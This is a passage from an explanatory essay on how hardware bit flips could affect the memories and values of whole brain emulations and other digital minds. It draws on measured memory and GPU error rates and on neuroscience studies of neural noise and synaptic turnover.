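# Hardware errors and the stability of values in digital minds

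## Digital minds, bit errors and values

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether engineers design it from scratch or copy it from a brain. Like all software, it would exist as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Hardware errors sometimes change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, for example when a particle strikes a memory cell or a worn circuit miscalculates. Such a change, called a bit flip, might discolour one dot in a photograph, but its effects on a mind are harder to predict because the same kind of data would hold the mind's memories, skills and values.

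Suppose someone copies a woman's brain into a computer and runs the copy for five hundred years, during which a bit in the copy's data occasionally changes. At the end, is the copy still the same sort of person, with the same loyalties and the same sense of what is worth doing? If not, could her keepers have prevented the change?

### Whole brain emulation

The most fully worked-out proposal for copying a mind is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, describes how technicians would scan the structure of one brain in fine detail and build a software model from the scan. They would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but they would not have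 to understand how the brain produces thought. The behaviour of the whole should follow from the parts and their rules.

Unlike a simulation, an emulation reproduces the inner causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Hardware errors act on the inner causes, which differ between the diary model and the emulation even though the two may sound alike, so evidence about one should be applied to the other only with care.

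Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of one that anyone has mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the human number, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the group had to estimate the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and that the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of biological time. Nobody has finished emulating a small animal either. When hobbyists connected the wiring map of a fruit fly to video games in 2026, Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between any two neurons, but omits their exact strength and delay, and the electrical properties of the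 neurons themselves. Even the worm *C. elegans* has not been successfully emulated, though biologists have known its wiring for decades. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researcher Davy Deng concludes from the worm that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. Any claim about errors in an emulated person therefore has to rest on indirect evidence from measurements of hardware, neuroscience, experiments with faults in artificial networks, and the mathematics of reliable computing.

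The amount of data needed to store a person depends on how much biological detail matters. The Oxford workshop leaned towards a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also follows the chemistry inside the cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking network would need about 8,000 terabytes and the chemical model a million terabytes. Schons allows 1 to 100 kilobytes for a fairly simple model neuron, or between 86 and 8,600 terabytes for a human brain. There are also philosophical reasons to expect the larger figures. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is sceptical that copying the wiring would be enough to reproduce a person's character, intelligence and experience. If finer detail matters, the copy has to include it, which leaves more bits exposed to errors. Even 8,000 terabytes is 64 quadrillion bits, so a fault that hits any given bit extremely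 rarely would still hit some bit quite often.

### Code, parameters and state

Sandberg and Bostrom write the working of such a system as a rule that carries it from one moment to the next:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t, meaning the momentary activity of every part of the model. I is the input, for instance from the senses, and f is the update rule. The rule consists of program code and parameters. The code contains the general equations for how each type of neuron responds. The parameters are a very long list of lasting numbers, such as the strength of each connection, that make the equations describe a particular brain. An artificial mind not based on biology also has state, code and parameters, and a bit flip has a different effect in each.

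The code is a tiny part of a digital mind because billions of neurons can use the same set of equations, so a random bit flip will seldom land in it. If one does, the most obvious result is a crash, in which the processor reaches an instruction it cannot carry out and the program stops. But the program might also keep running with a slightly wrong equation, and the error would then affect every neuron that uses it.

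A wrong parameter affects far less of the mind, perhaps one connection among 10<sup>15</sup>, but every later computation that uses the connection uses the wrong value until something rewrites it. In most cases the memory chip itself is undamaged (engineers call this a soft error), so writing the correct value back repairs the fault completely, provided that a copy of that value survives. Learning complicates this, because it may compensate for the error or build on it. Long-term memories and settled dispositions would presumably be stored in the parameters, so these are the obvious place to look for lasting changes of personality.

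State is much shorter-lived than parameters. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about a thousand updates per simulated second for a spiking network, so a false value in the state is soon replaced, although it may already have influenced neurons downstream. There is clinical evidence that a person can survive losing far more of the brain's state than a single value. Some coma patients reawaken, and some people whose brain activity stopped after near-drowning in cold water have recovered as themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom infer that an emulation started without the original's momentary activity would probably lose only its memory of the time just before the scan. However, these cases involve lost activity, and false activity might be worse. Experimenters have influenced animals' sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, and in a brain that learns, activity changes the connections between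 neurons. A disturbance of the state will usually pass, but it could first alter a decision or cause a lasting error in a parameter.

### What one flip does to a number

How large an error is depends on which bit flips. Suppose that a connection has a strength of 0.5 and that the computer stores it in the common 16-bit floating-point format. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction, and the value is

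(−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 2<sup>exponent − 15</sup> × (1 + fraction/1024).

For 0.5 the sign is 0, the exponent is 14 and the fraction is 0, so the sixteen bits read 0 01110 0000000000. These are some of the numbers that a single flip can turn it into:

| Bit that flips | Strength afterwards |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
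| Second-highest exponent bit | about 0.002 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Ten of the sixteen bits store the fraction, and flipping any one of them raises the strength by between 0.1% and 50%. Flipping the sign bit makes a connection that used to excite the next neuron inhibit it. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the strength by 65,536. This one connection would then outweigh everything else the neuron receives, unless the program limits the values it accepts. A critical bit is one whose flip does serious damage by itself.

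These effects depend on the number format, which engineers choose. Sandberg and Bostrom budget a single byte for many of their variables. If a byte holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, the worst flip changes the value by 128, which is serious but much less severe than a change by a factor of 65,536.

### Values and value drift

Whether a damaged connection could amount to a change of values depends on what values are, and a workable definition is based on behaviour. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which examines how long institutions run by artificial minds could keep to their aims, counts a system as having a goal if it systematically chooses actions that are good at achieving it, apart from occasional accidental lapses. On this approach, values are stable patterns of choice, and they show most clearly when a system has to give up one good thing for another. Personality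 is a wider pattern that also includes temper, humour and habits of reaction. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a fitting test for it, in which people who knew the original person should be unable to tell whether an answer comes from that person or from the emulation.

One can apply this definition without first settling whether a digital mind is conscious. Its weakness is that a pattern of choice is visible only in the situations the mind faces. A mind could change and then go decades without facing a dilemma in which it would now choose differently.

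Value drift is a change in what an agent aims at or cares about that the agent did not choose or would not endorse. It is easy to confuse with a crash, a lost ability or death. Suppose the woman in the computer is a doctor. If her program crashes, her keepers can restart her from a checkpoint, a saved copy of her running mind. If she can no longer read an X-ray, she has lost an ability. If every copy of her data is destroyed, she is dead. If her values drift, she practises as skilfully as ever but no longer cares whether her patients suffer. The machine may not detect any fault, and she would struggle to notice the change herself because she would be judging it by her new values. For the same reason, the endorsement that counts is her earlier self's.

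Many changes in values are not drift in this sense. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's values shift with hunger, age, social pressure, new information and new arguments. Someone persuaded by an argument will often be glad of the change. A digital person who lives for five hundred years will change a good deal even on perfect hardware. It makes little sense to blame bit flips for how she has changed unless the damage they do stands out from these ordinary changes.

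### Error correction, and four views of what it achieves

The simplest protection is to keep three copies of the data and take a majority vote on every bit. If the copies read 1, 1 and 0, the computer changes the 0 to a 1, so a single flip does no harm. The vote fails when two copies of the same bit go wrong before the next comparison. If each copy is wrong one time in a thousand, that happens only about three times in a million. Error-correcting codes add check bits instead of full copies, which gives similar protection with less storage.

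The majority vote relies on the three copies failing independently. If one cause corrupts all three (a common-mode failure), the wrong answer has the majority. The vote also takes no account of what the bits mean. If the mind, while running without any fault, changes a connection from 0.5 to 0.4 as it learns, the vote will protect 0.4.

Opinions differ on how well error correction can protect a mind's values, though some of the disagreements are less direct than they look. *AGI and Lock-in* takes the most confident position, that redundancy can virtually eliminate small hardware errors in storage, communication and computation, with overhead that stays manageable even for enormous computations. On this view, preserving the woman's values over five centuries would be a matter of routine maintenance.

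An emulation might need little maintenance, however, because brains tolerate faults. Sandberg and Bostrom note that meaningful activity arises in the brain despite significant noise. They suggest that an emulation whose errors stayed below the level of that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the courses the original might have taken. Their argument concerns inaccuracies in the model and its parameters. Many bit flips would cause similarly small inaccuracies, but a flip that changed a value from 0.5 to 32,768 would not, and the argument does not obviously cover it.

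A third view is that bit-level correction misses the errors that matter. *AGI and Lock-in* also provides the case for this view. Correction keeps data as written and programs running as designed, but a mind that learns changes even then. Human values seem to be a loose combination of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If a digital mind's values are like that, new experience could shift them even without any bit errors. Hardware errors could therefore be negligible even if value drift is not.

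Finally, it may be a mistake to expect the copy to stay the same at all. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that even a replica of a specific person's mind would diverge from the original over time, partly because of the role of noise in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulations may diverge. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other step by step. But they expect each emulation to stay within the range of what the original would have done under the same noise. A flipped bit might then be one more accident among many. However, copies can diverge in their histories without diverging in their values. Two copies of the woman could spend their centuries in different work and different company and still want the same things.

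## How often hardware corrupts data

A memory chip very rarely corrupts any particular bit, but published rates differ by a factor of more than a million. Much of the difference comes from how researchers count errors. Some count every wrong reading, so one broken cell can add thousands to the total, while others count each broken cell once. For a memory large enough to store a simulated brain, the first method can give tens of millions of errors a day and the second a few dozen.

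### What makes a bit flip

A running digital mind would be stored mainly in DRAM, the working memory of most computers. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer rewrites every cell many times a second. If something adds or drains enough charge between two rewrites, the bit changes, and the computer then keeps rewriting the wrong value.

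Cosmic radiation is one source of stray charge. As Brazil (2021) explains in *Cosmic challenge*, protons and helium nuclei from space strike the atmosphere at nearly the speed of light and set off showers of other particles. Most of the particles that reach the ground are fast neutrons, which arrive at a rate of about 13 per square centimetre per hour. Nearly all of them pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one hits an atom in the silicon and releases charge that can flip a nearby cell, causing a soft error. Slower neutrons can be captured by boron-10, an isotope present in many chips. The boron nucleus then splits into lithium and an alpha particle, which also releases charge. Radioactive impurities in a chip's packaging emit alpha particles too, so even a computer deep underground would have some bit flips.

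In a 2003 Belgian election, a voting machine gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2<sup>12</sup>, the amount a count gains when its thirteenth bit from the right changes from 0 to 1. The usual explanation is that a particle struck the machine and flipped that bit.

Many bit flips have causes other than radiation. A memory cell with a manufacturing flaw may lose its charge too quickly. A program that repeatedly opens one row of cells can disturb the row beside it, an effect called row hammer. A loose connection can garble bits on their way between memory and processor. A worn or badly made circuit in the processor can also produce wrong results. If it adds two numbers incorrectly, memory checks will not detect the error, because the memory accurately stores the wrong sum it received. A wrong result that the hardware does not report is called silent data corruption.

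### Error rates in memory

Engineers usually report error rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation, for a whole chip or for a million bits. Multiplying by 24 and dividing by a billion and by the number of bits gives a rate per bit per day, which can be compared across studies.

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) was the first large study of memory in everyday use. It covered most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008, using hardware counters that record the mistakes found by error-correcting codes. The error rate was 25,000 to 75,000 FIT (failures per billion hours of operation) per million bits, or between 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> and 1.8 × 10<sup>−9</sup> errors per bit per day. Earlier studies had reported 200 to 5,000 FIT per million bits. Over 8% of the memory modules (the circuit boards that carry the chips) had at least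 one correctable error in a year, and 0.22% had an uncorrectable one.

Error counts overstate how often something new goes wrong, however, because the counter goes up each time the computer reads a damaged cell. *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015) separated faults, the underlying causes, from errors, the wrong values that result, and compared two supercomputers, Hopper in Oakland and Cielo in Los Alamos. Hopper logged about four times as many errors as Cielo but had a lower fault rate per chip, 25 faults per billion hours (FIT) against Cielo's 40. Each chip held a gigabit, so these rates come to about 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>−16</sup> faults per bit per day, roughly a million times lower than Google's error rate.

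Hopper and Cielo both had error-correcting memory. The most direct measurement of the error rate before correction comes from an experimental cluster in Barcelona that had memory without error correction. In *Unprotected Computing*, Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues (2016) wrote known patterns into the idle memory of 923 machines for 13 months, read them back and recorded every mismatch. They discarded one broken machine that had produced over 98% of the 25 million log entries, and counted repeated readings of the same fault as one error. That left 55,000 errors in 12,135 terabyte-hours, or 1.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per bit per day. The machines were idle during the scans, so the rate might be higher in a computer that runs a mind. At Google, memory modules in heavily used machines had 4 to 10 times as many correctable errors as those in lightly used ones.

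MareNostrum 3, a production supercomputer in the same city, shows roughly how many errors a good code can correct. Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024), in *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, counted 4.5 million corrected errors and 71 uncorrected ones over about two years, or 7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> and 1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> per bit per day. The machine used chipkill, a family of codes that can compensate for the failure of an entire chip. The hardware reported the 71 uncorrected errors, so the operators knew that the data was bad.

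Undetected errors are more troublesome for a mind than detected ones. Sridharan and colleagues calculated the rate of faults in Cielo that could have been missed by SEC-DED, a simpler and very common code that corrects one wrong bit in a word and detects two. The rate ranged from 0.2 FIT per chip for the best manufacturer to 21.7 for the worst. These are upper limits, because the calculation treats every error of three or more bits as undetectable and a real code catches some of them.

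Newer memory chips still develop faults. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in a corrigendum to *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, report 72 and 96 FIT per chip for two manufacturers of DDR4, the generation after the chips in Hopper and Cielo. SEC-DED would leave 17 and 23 FIT uncorrected, while chipkill would correct every fault confined to a single chip. Each chip failed more often than those in the older machines, but if the chips held 8 gigabits, a common size for DDR4, each bit failed somewhat less often.

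| Study | What the figure counts | Rate per bit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Corrected errors, with repeats | 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> to 1.8 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| Bautista-Gomez and colleagues | Raw errors, without repeats | 1.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| Boixaderas and colleagues | Corrected errors, with repeats | 7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| Sridharan and colleagues | Faults | 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
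| Beigi and colleagues | Faults, assuming 8-gigabit chips | 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| Boixaderas and colleagues | Errors left after chipkill | 1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| Beigi and colleagues | Faults that defeat SEC-DED, assuming 8-gigabit chips | 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |
| Sridharan and colleagues | Faults that SEC-DED might miss altogether | 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |

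### Why averages mislead

Few machines in the Barcelona cluster had an error rate near the average. Three machines produced nearly all of the 55,000 errors. The worst had over 50,000 errors across more than 11,000 addresses, so Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suspected a loose connection or a part outside the memory cells. Each of the other two had a single bad cell that flipped thousands of times. The remaining 920 or so machines had fewer than 30 errors between them, a rate below 10<sup>−14</sup> per bit per day. If the researchers had kept the broken machine and every repeated reading in their count, the cluster's rate would have been about 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, nearly a million times higher.

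Google's servers were similar. Modules with at least one correctable error in a year averaged 20,000 to 140,000 errors, depending on the type of machine, but the median was only 42 to 167. A module that had one error was 13 to 228 times more likely than others to have another in the same month. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most of the errors probably came from physical defects. Beigi and colleagues classify only 39% of one manufacturer's faults and 28% of the other's as likely transient. A corrected error in a defective cell is liable to come back until someone replaces the chip or stops using that part of it.

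Clustering helps because a machine that fails repeatedly is easy to find. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues excluded the worst machine from their logs and simulated taking any other machine out of service for five days once it began to malfunction. The number of errors fell from 4,779 to 131. But some of the most dangerous errors came without warning. Seven errors changed four or more bits of a 32-bit word, enough for a simple error-checking code to miss them, and they occurred in five machines that had no other kind of error all year.

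Faults can also damage several bits at once. In the Barcelona cluster, 85 errors changed more than one bit of the same word, and the altered bits were usually a few places apart rather than adjacent. Far more often, single bits flipped at the same moment in different words of one machine, in up to 36 words at a time. The researchers suspect that these cells were close together on the chip even though their addresses were not. In the DDR4 study, about 23% of faults affected multiple bits, sometimes a whole row or column of cells and occasionally an entire chip. If an emulation stored each neuron's connections side by side, which would be a natural arrangement, a failed row could damage hundreds of one neuron's connections and leave the rest of the brain untouched. The same number of random flips would instead spread the damage across many neurons.

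### Processors that calculate wrongly

Error-correcting codes in memory protect stored data, but they cannot catch a mistake made during a calculation or on an unprotected path between components (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*). These mistakes are often caused by a manufacturing defect or an ageing part, and may appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

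Today's large neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators, and an emulation might well do the same. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors in Delta, a supercomputer with several generations of Nvidia GPUs. GPU memory was more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, with an average time between errors over 30 times longer. These figures cover only errors that the system logged, so they do not measure how often the processors produced wrong results without being detected.

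Researchers need to know the right answer to detect a silent error. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they failed tests with known answers. They ran the same language model training calculations on each machine and on a healthy one, and compared the results number by number. The worst machine got almost 3% of the values wrong in one kind of calculation. Another made mistakes in only one of the four kinds of calculation, where it got about seven values in a quadrillion wrong. Three machines made no mistakes in this experiment, although they had failed the provider's tests. On the other machines, errors tended to come in bursts separated by long correct stretches. Some of the machines had been healthy when they entered service, so testing hardware only when it is new would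 miss some faults.

Operators count wrong calculations by incident rather than per bit per day, because the error occurs in an operation and not in a stored bit. According to Ma and colleagues, Google estimated that silent corruption disturbed the training of its Gemini models every week or two, and Meta blamed it for six interruptions in 54 days while training a model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta's figure works out to about one incident per 390 years of GPU time.

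Radiation tests suggest that errors are much more frequent. Physicists at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain exposed GPUs to a neutron beam 1.5 billion times as intense as the natural background and checked the output of programs whose correct results they knew. Brazil reports that their measurements, scaled down to ground level, imply one error per GPU every 3.2 years. That is over a hundred times Meta's rate, but the physicists looked for any wrong output, while Meta counted only faults that interrupted the work and that engineers then traced to silent corruption. The GPU models also differed. For the 14,000 GPUs of the Fudan simulation, the beam test implies an error about every two hours, and Meta's rate implies one about every ten days. The true number of silent errors could be higher than either figure, because a neutron beam does not reproduce manufacturing defects and Meta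 could not count errors it never noticed.

### Altitude and space

Air absorbs much of the shower of particles that cosmic rays produce, so radiation increases with altitude. Hopper stood almost at sea level and Cielo at 2,200 metres, where the flow of neutrons is about six times as strong. The two machines used the same type of memory from the same three manufacturers, so Sridharan and colleagues could look for an effect of altitude. Transient faults were 2.9 times as frequent in Cielo as in Hopper for the first manufacturer's chips and 1.7 times as frequent for the second's, but slightly less frequent for the third's.

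These ratios give a rough estimate of the neutrons' share. If faults due to neutrons rise in proportion to the number of neutrons, and all other transient faults stay the same, then neutrons cause about 38% of the transient faults at sea level in the first manufacturer's chips, 14% in the second's, and practically none in the third's. Since many faults are not transient, cosmic rays probably cause only a minority of all memory faults near sea level.

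The measurements from Barcelona, 100 metres above sea level, are consistent with this. Boixaderas and colleagues compared the error logs of both Barcelona machines with readings from a neutron detector elsewhere in Spain and found no sign that cosmic rays influenced the errors. In the earlier study of the unprotected cluster, errors of several bits had peaked around noon, and the researchers had suspected the sun was the cause. Boixaderas and colleagues rejected this explanation because the neutron count does not vary with the time of day. Particles do seem to cause most of the faults in processor caches, which consist of SRAM, a faster type of memory. Sridharan and colleagues found that SRAM faults in Hopper were about as frequent as particle-beam tests had predicted, or slightly more so.

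Three metres of concrete would stop the neutrons, according to Brazil, and engineers at Los Alamos have considered putting data centres deep underground. An emulation running there would still be exposed to errors from leaky memory cells, worn circuits and loose connections.

In orbit, protons and helium nuclei strike chips directly because there is no atmosphere to absorb them. Spacecraft designers often store critical bits two or three times for this reason. Altenbernd and colleagues consider silent corruption from radiation comparatively rare on the ground, but expect it to matter more if companies carry out their proposals to build data centres in space. Error rates from Oakland or Barcelona would be a poor guide for a digital mind running in such a data centre.

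### Flips in an emulated brain

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a network of spiking neurons would take 8,000 terabytes to store, at 8 bytes for each of 10<sup>15</sup> connections. Four bytes record which neuron the connection leads to, and four hold variables that describe the connection's condition. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a large computer to be able to hold all of this in working memory within the foreseeable future, so the relevant error rates are those for DRAM.

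The total is 6.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. With the Barcelona rate rounded up to 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per bit per day, the number of raw flips is

6.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> = 960,000 per day,

or 28 billion in 80 years. As a share of the whole this is tiny. If nobody repaired anything and the flips fell evenly, about one bit in 2.3 million would have flipped by the end, which would affect one connection in 36,000. Half of the flips would land in the bytes that record where a connection leads, and would join a neuron to the wrong partner instead of changing the strength of a link.

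The result scales with the size of the emulation and with the rate. The smallest size in the table is the low end of Schons's range, and the largest is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a model that includes the cells' chemistry. The last two columns use a rate of 7.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, an upper limit for the Barcelona cluster without its three worst machines.

| Storage | Flips per day | Flips in 80 years | Per day without the worst machines | In 80 years without the worst machines |
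|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 terabytes | 10,000 | 300 million | 5 | 150,000 |
| 8,000 terabytes | 960,000 | 28 billion | 470 | 14 million |
| 1 million terabytes | 120 million | 3.5 trillion | 59,000 | 1.7 billion |

Replacing bad hardware promptly would thus protect the woman in the computer about as much as shrinking her data two-thousandfold. These lower figures leave out rare faults that destroy a lot of data at once. Eight thousand terabytes would fill about 7.5 million chips of 8 gigabits. Beigi and colleagues report faults that affect an entire chip at rates of 0.4 and 0.72 FIT, so one would occur somewhere in the emulation every one to two weeks and could corrupt up to a gigabyte of it. One such fault might corrupt more bits than individual bit flips do in years.

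Built-in correction makes these numbers far smaller. At MareNostrum's rate of uncorrected errors, an emulation of 8,000 terabytes would have about seven a day, and its operators would know about them. The number of undetected errors depends on the error-correcting code and the chips. Cielo had about 270 terabytes of memory, and Sridharan and colleagues calculate that with SEC-DED alone, a machine of its size could have suffered an undetected error every 0.8 days with the worst manufacturer's chips and every 85 days with the best. The emulation would need almost 30 times as much memory, so on the same assumptions it would have an undetected error about every 40 minutes with the worst chips and every three days with the best.

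## What bit errors would do to an emulated brain

At the error rate of the Barcelona cluster, an emulation of 8,000 terabytes without error correction would have about 11 bit flips a second. A living brain has far more errors than that every second, yet most people keep their character for decades. Living brains are therefore a natural guide to how much damage an emulation could tolerate. The comparison works well for errors in the state but is less reliable for errors in the parameters, because hardware can cause some kinds of damage that biology cannot.

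### One spike more or less

A bit flip in the number that stores a model neuron's voltage can create or cancel a spike, the brief pulse with which neurons signal to each other. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) uses model neurons whose voltage rises and falls with their input. When the voltage passes a peak of about +50 millivolts, the program registers a spike and resets the voltage. A resting neuron sits near −65 millivolts. If the computer stores that value as a 16-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by only 0.06 millivolts. Flipping the sign bit makes it +65, which is above the peak, so the program registers a spike that the neuron's input did not cause. A neuron at −45 millivolts may be about to fire, but flipping the lowest exponent bit lowers its voltage to −90 and prevents the spike.

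If a bit error gives a simulated neuron the wrong voltage and makes it fire, the program replaces that voltage about a millisecond later, but by then the false spike is on its way to thousands of other neurons.

Izhikevich and Edelman tested how a single spike affects the activity of a simulated brain. Their model had a million neurons and almost half a billion connections, with large-scale wiring taken from a scan of a human brain. They ran it for half an hour of model time with random background signals, which let the connections adjust. When they switched the random signals off, the neurons kept firing. They then ran the model twice from the same starting point, adding one spike in the second run. The two runs looked alike at first, but the extra spike set off some spikes and prevented others until the activity of every neuron had changed. On average, the runs took 400 milliseconds to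 move one standard deviation apart. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no significant difference. A weaker disturbance, a single incoming signal at one neuron, took longer to spread and often had no effect.

Real brains also amplify single spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) found that one extra spike in a neuron in the part of the rat brain that processes whisker touch led to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. From this they calculated that a neuron's voltage must fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. Flipping any of the six lowest fraction bits of a resting voltage changes it by 2 millivolts or less, so most flips in the fraction would change the voltage by less than its normal noise.

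Inhibition keeps spikes from multiplying until the whole brain fires at once, which would soon happen if every spike caused 28 more and each of those another 28. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, simulated a network of neurons that inhibit one another and deleted a single spike. The neurons it would have inhibited fired a little more, which inhibited others, and on average one extra spike made up for the missing one. The network's firing rate returned to normal almost immediately, but the pattern of which neuron fired when diverged exponentially from the undisturbed run and within milliseconds no longer resembled it.

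Very small disturbances died out in the same network. Monteforte and Wolf picture its possible histories as a tangle of narrow tubes. A disturbance that stays inside the tube fades, and one that leaves it puts the network on a different course. The probability that a disturbance of size ε changes the course is

P(ε) = 1 − e<sup>−ε/r</sup>,

where r is the typical radius of a tube. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/(ν√(KN)), where ν is the average firing rate, N the number of neurons and K the number of inputs to each. KN is therefore the number of connections. Their network had 10 million connections and an emulated human brain would have about 10<sup>15</sup>, so if the relation holds at that scale, the tubes would be 10,000 times narrower. Even a flip of 0.06 millivolts might then be enough to change the course of the activity.

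The timing of the flip may also matter. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024) reports that networks of neurons that start their spikes very abruptly are nearly stable for long periods, with short bursts of intense instability in between. The paper's calculations suggest that real cortical neurons start their spikes this abruptly. A small error might fade during a stable period but would spread during a burst.

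### Why behaviour need not change

Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret their result. It could mean that single spikes are too volatile to matter and only the statistics of firing do, or that every spike helps shape behaviour. Later work mostly supports the first interpretation.

One reason is that a brain's detailed activity is never repeatable. Synapses often fail to pass on the spikes that reach them. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, cite a success rate of about 50% for one type of connection in slices of brain tissue, and an estimate of about 10% for the same connection in a living animal. If each of 10<sup>15</sup> connections received one spike a second and half of the signals failed, 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> would fail each second, compared with 11 bit flips.

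Nolte and colleagues measured the effect of such failures in a detailed model of 31,346 neurons from rat cortex. They saved the model's state and resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as they ever would. With the randomness switched off, one extra spike also made two runs diverge, but more slowly. So in an emulation that includes the brain's own noise, the noise would change the course of activity before a flipped bit could.

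The model became much more reliable when Nolte and colleagues fed it signals recorded from a rat whose whisker had been moved. The overall pattern of firing was then nearly the same from run to run, and a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments each time, although the voltages still diverged. Even in the layer where most of the incoming fibres ended, they made up only 7% of the connections. Most neurons lost their reliability without the network's own wiring to pass on and strengthen the signal.

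In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the variation in the response was often as small as theoretically possible. This is further evidence that the noise London and colleagues calculated does not prevent a circuit from responding consistently.

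Averaging over many neurons also helps. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024) describes the fluctuations of single neurons in chaotic networks as uncorrelated. Uncorrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so an average over N neurons is √N times steadier than one neuron, or a hundred times steadier for 10,000. *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (Bauer, Keup and colleagues, 2026) reports a theoretical result that chaos scrambles such a population's representation of the differences between nearly identical stimuli but preserves larger differences. A chaotic brain might therefore respond differently to two almost indistinguishable faces without ever confusing a face with a house.

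The distinction is like the one between weather and climate. A small disturbance can decide whether it rains in Madrid on a certain day next year, but Madrid will still have dry summers. A person's values are like the climate because they are stable patterns of choice. They depend mainly on the parameters, so a bit flip in the state changes only particular choices. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from rodents' sense of touch and from models of small pieces of cortex. Nobody has tested in the same way whether moral choices are equally robust.

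A state error could still change a single decision. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, trained mice to lick a sensor when they noticed that selected neurons had been switched on with a laser. The mice began to notice at about 14 neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. The surrounding neurons became quieter, which offset the added activity. Other experimenters have obtained effects from a single neuron. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating one cell in the motor cortex can move a whisker, and stimulating one in the touch area has a weak but statistically significant effect on behaviour. Those experimenters typically made the cell fire repeatedly, whereas a flip in a voltage would usually add or remove one spike. A failed row of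 memory is more worrying because it could disturb hundreds of neighbouring neurons together, and the woman in the computer might then feel a touch on her hand when nothing is there.

If a bit flip tipped a close decision, an emulated person might take a job she would otherwise have turned down, and the new job might eventually change what she cares about. But a failed synapse could have tipped the same decision, and synapses fail trillions of times as often as bits flip.

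### Parameter errors and living synapses

A bit flip in a parameter lasts until something rewrites the parameter. Without repair, 80 years of flips would affect one connection in 36,000. Living brains change their connections far faster than that.

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches that researchers can watch through a microscope in a living animal. According to *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage*, new spines replace more than 5% of existing ones every day, even when the animal is not learning anything in particular. Estimates vary widely, however. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* cites rates from 4% a month to 40% in eight days, and suggests that the surgery needed to access the brain may explain part of the difference. In one region of the hippocampus, which is important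 for forming memories, the average spine lasts only one to two weeks.

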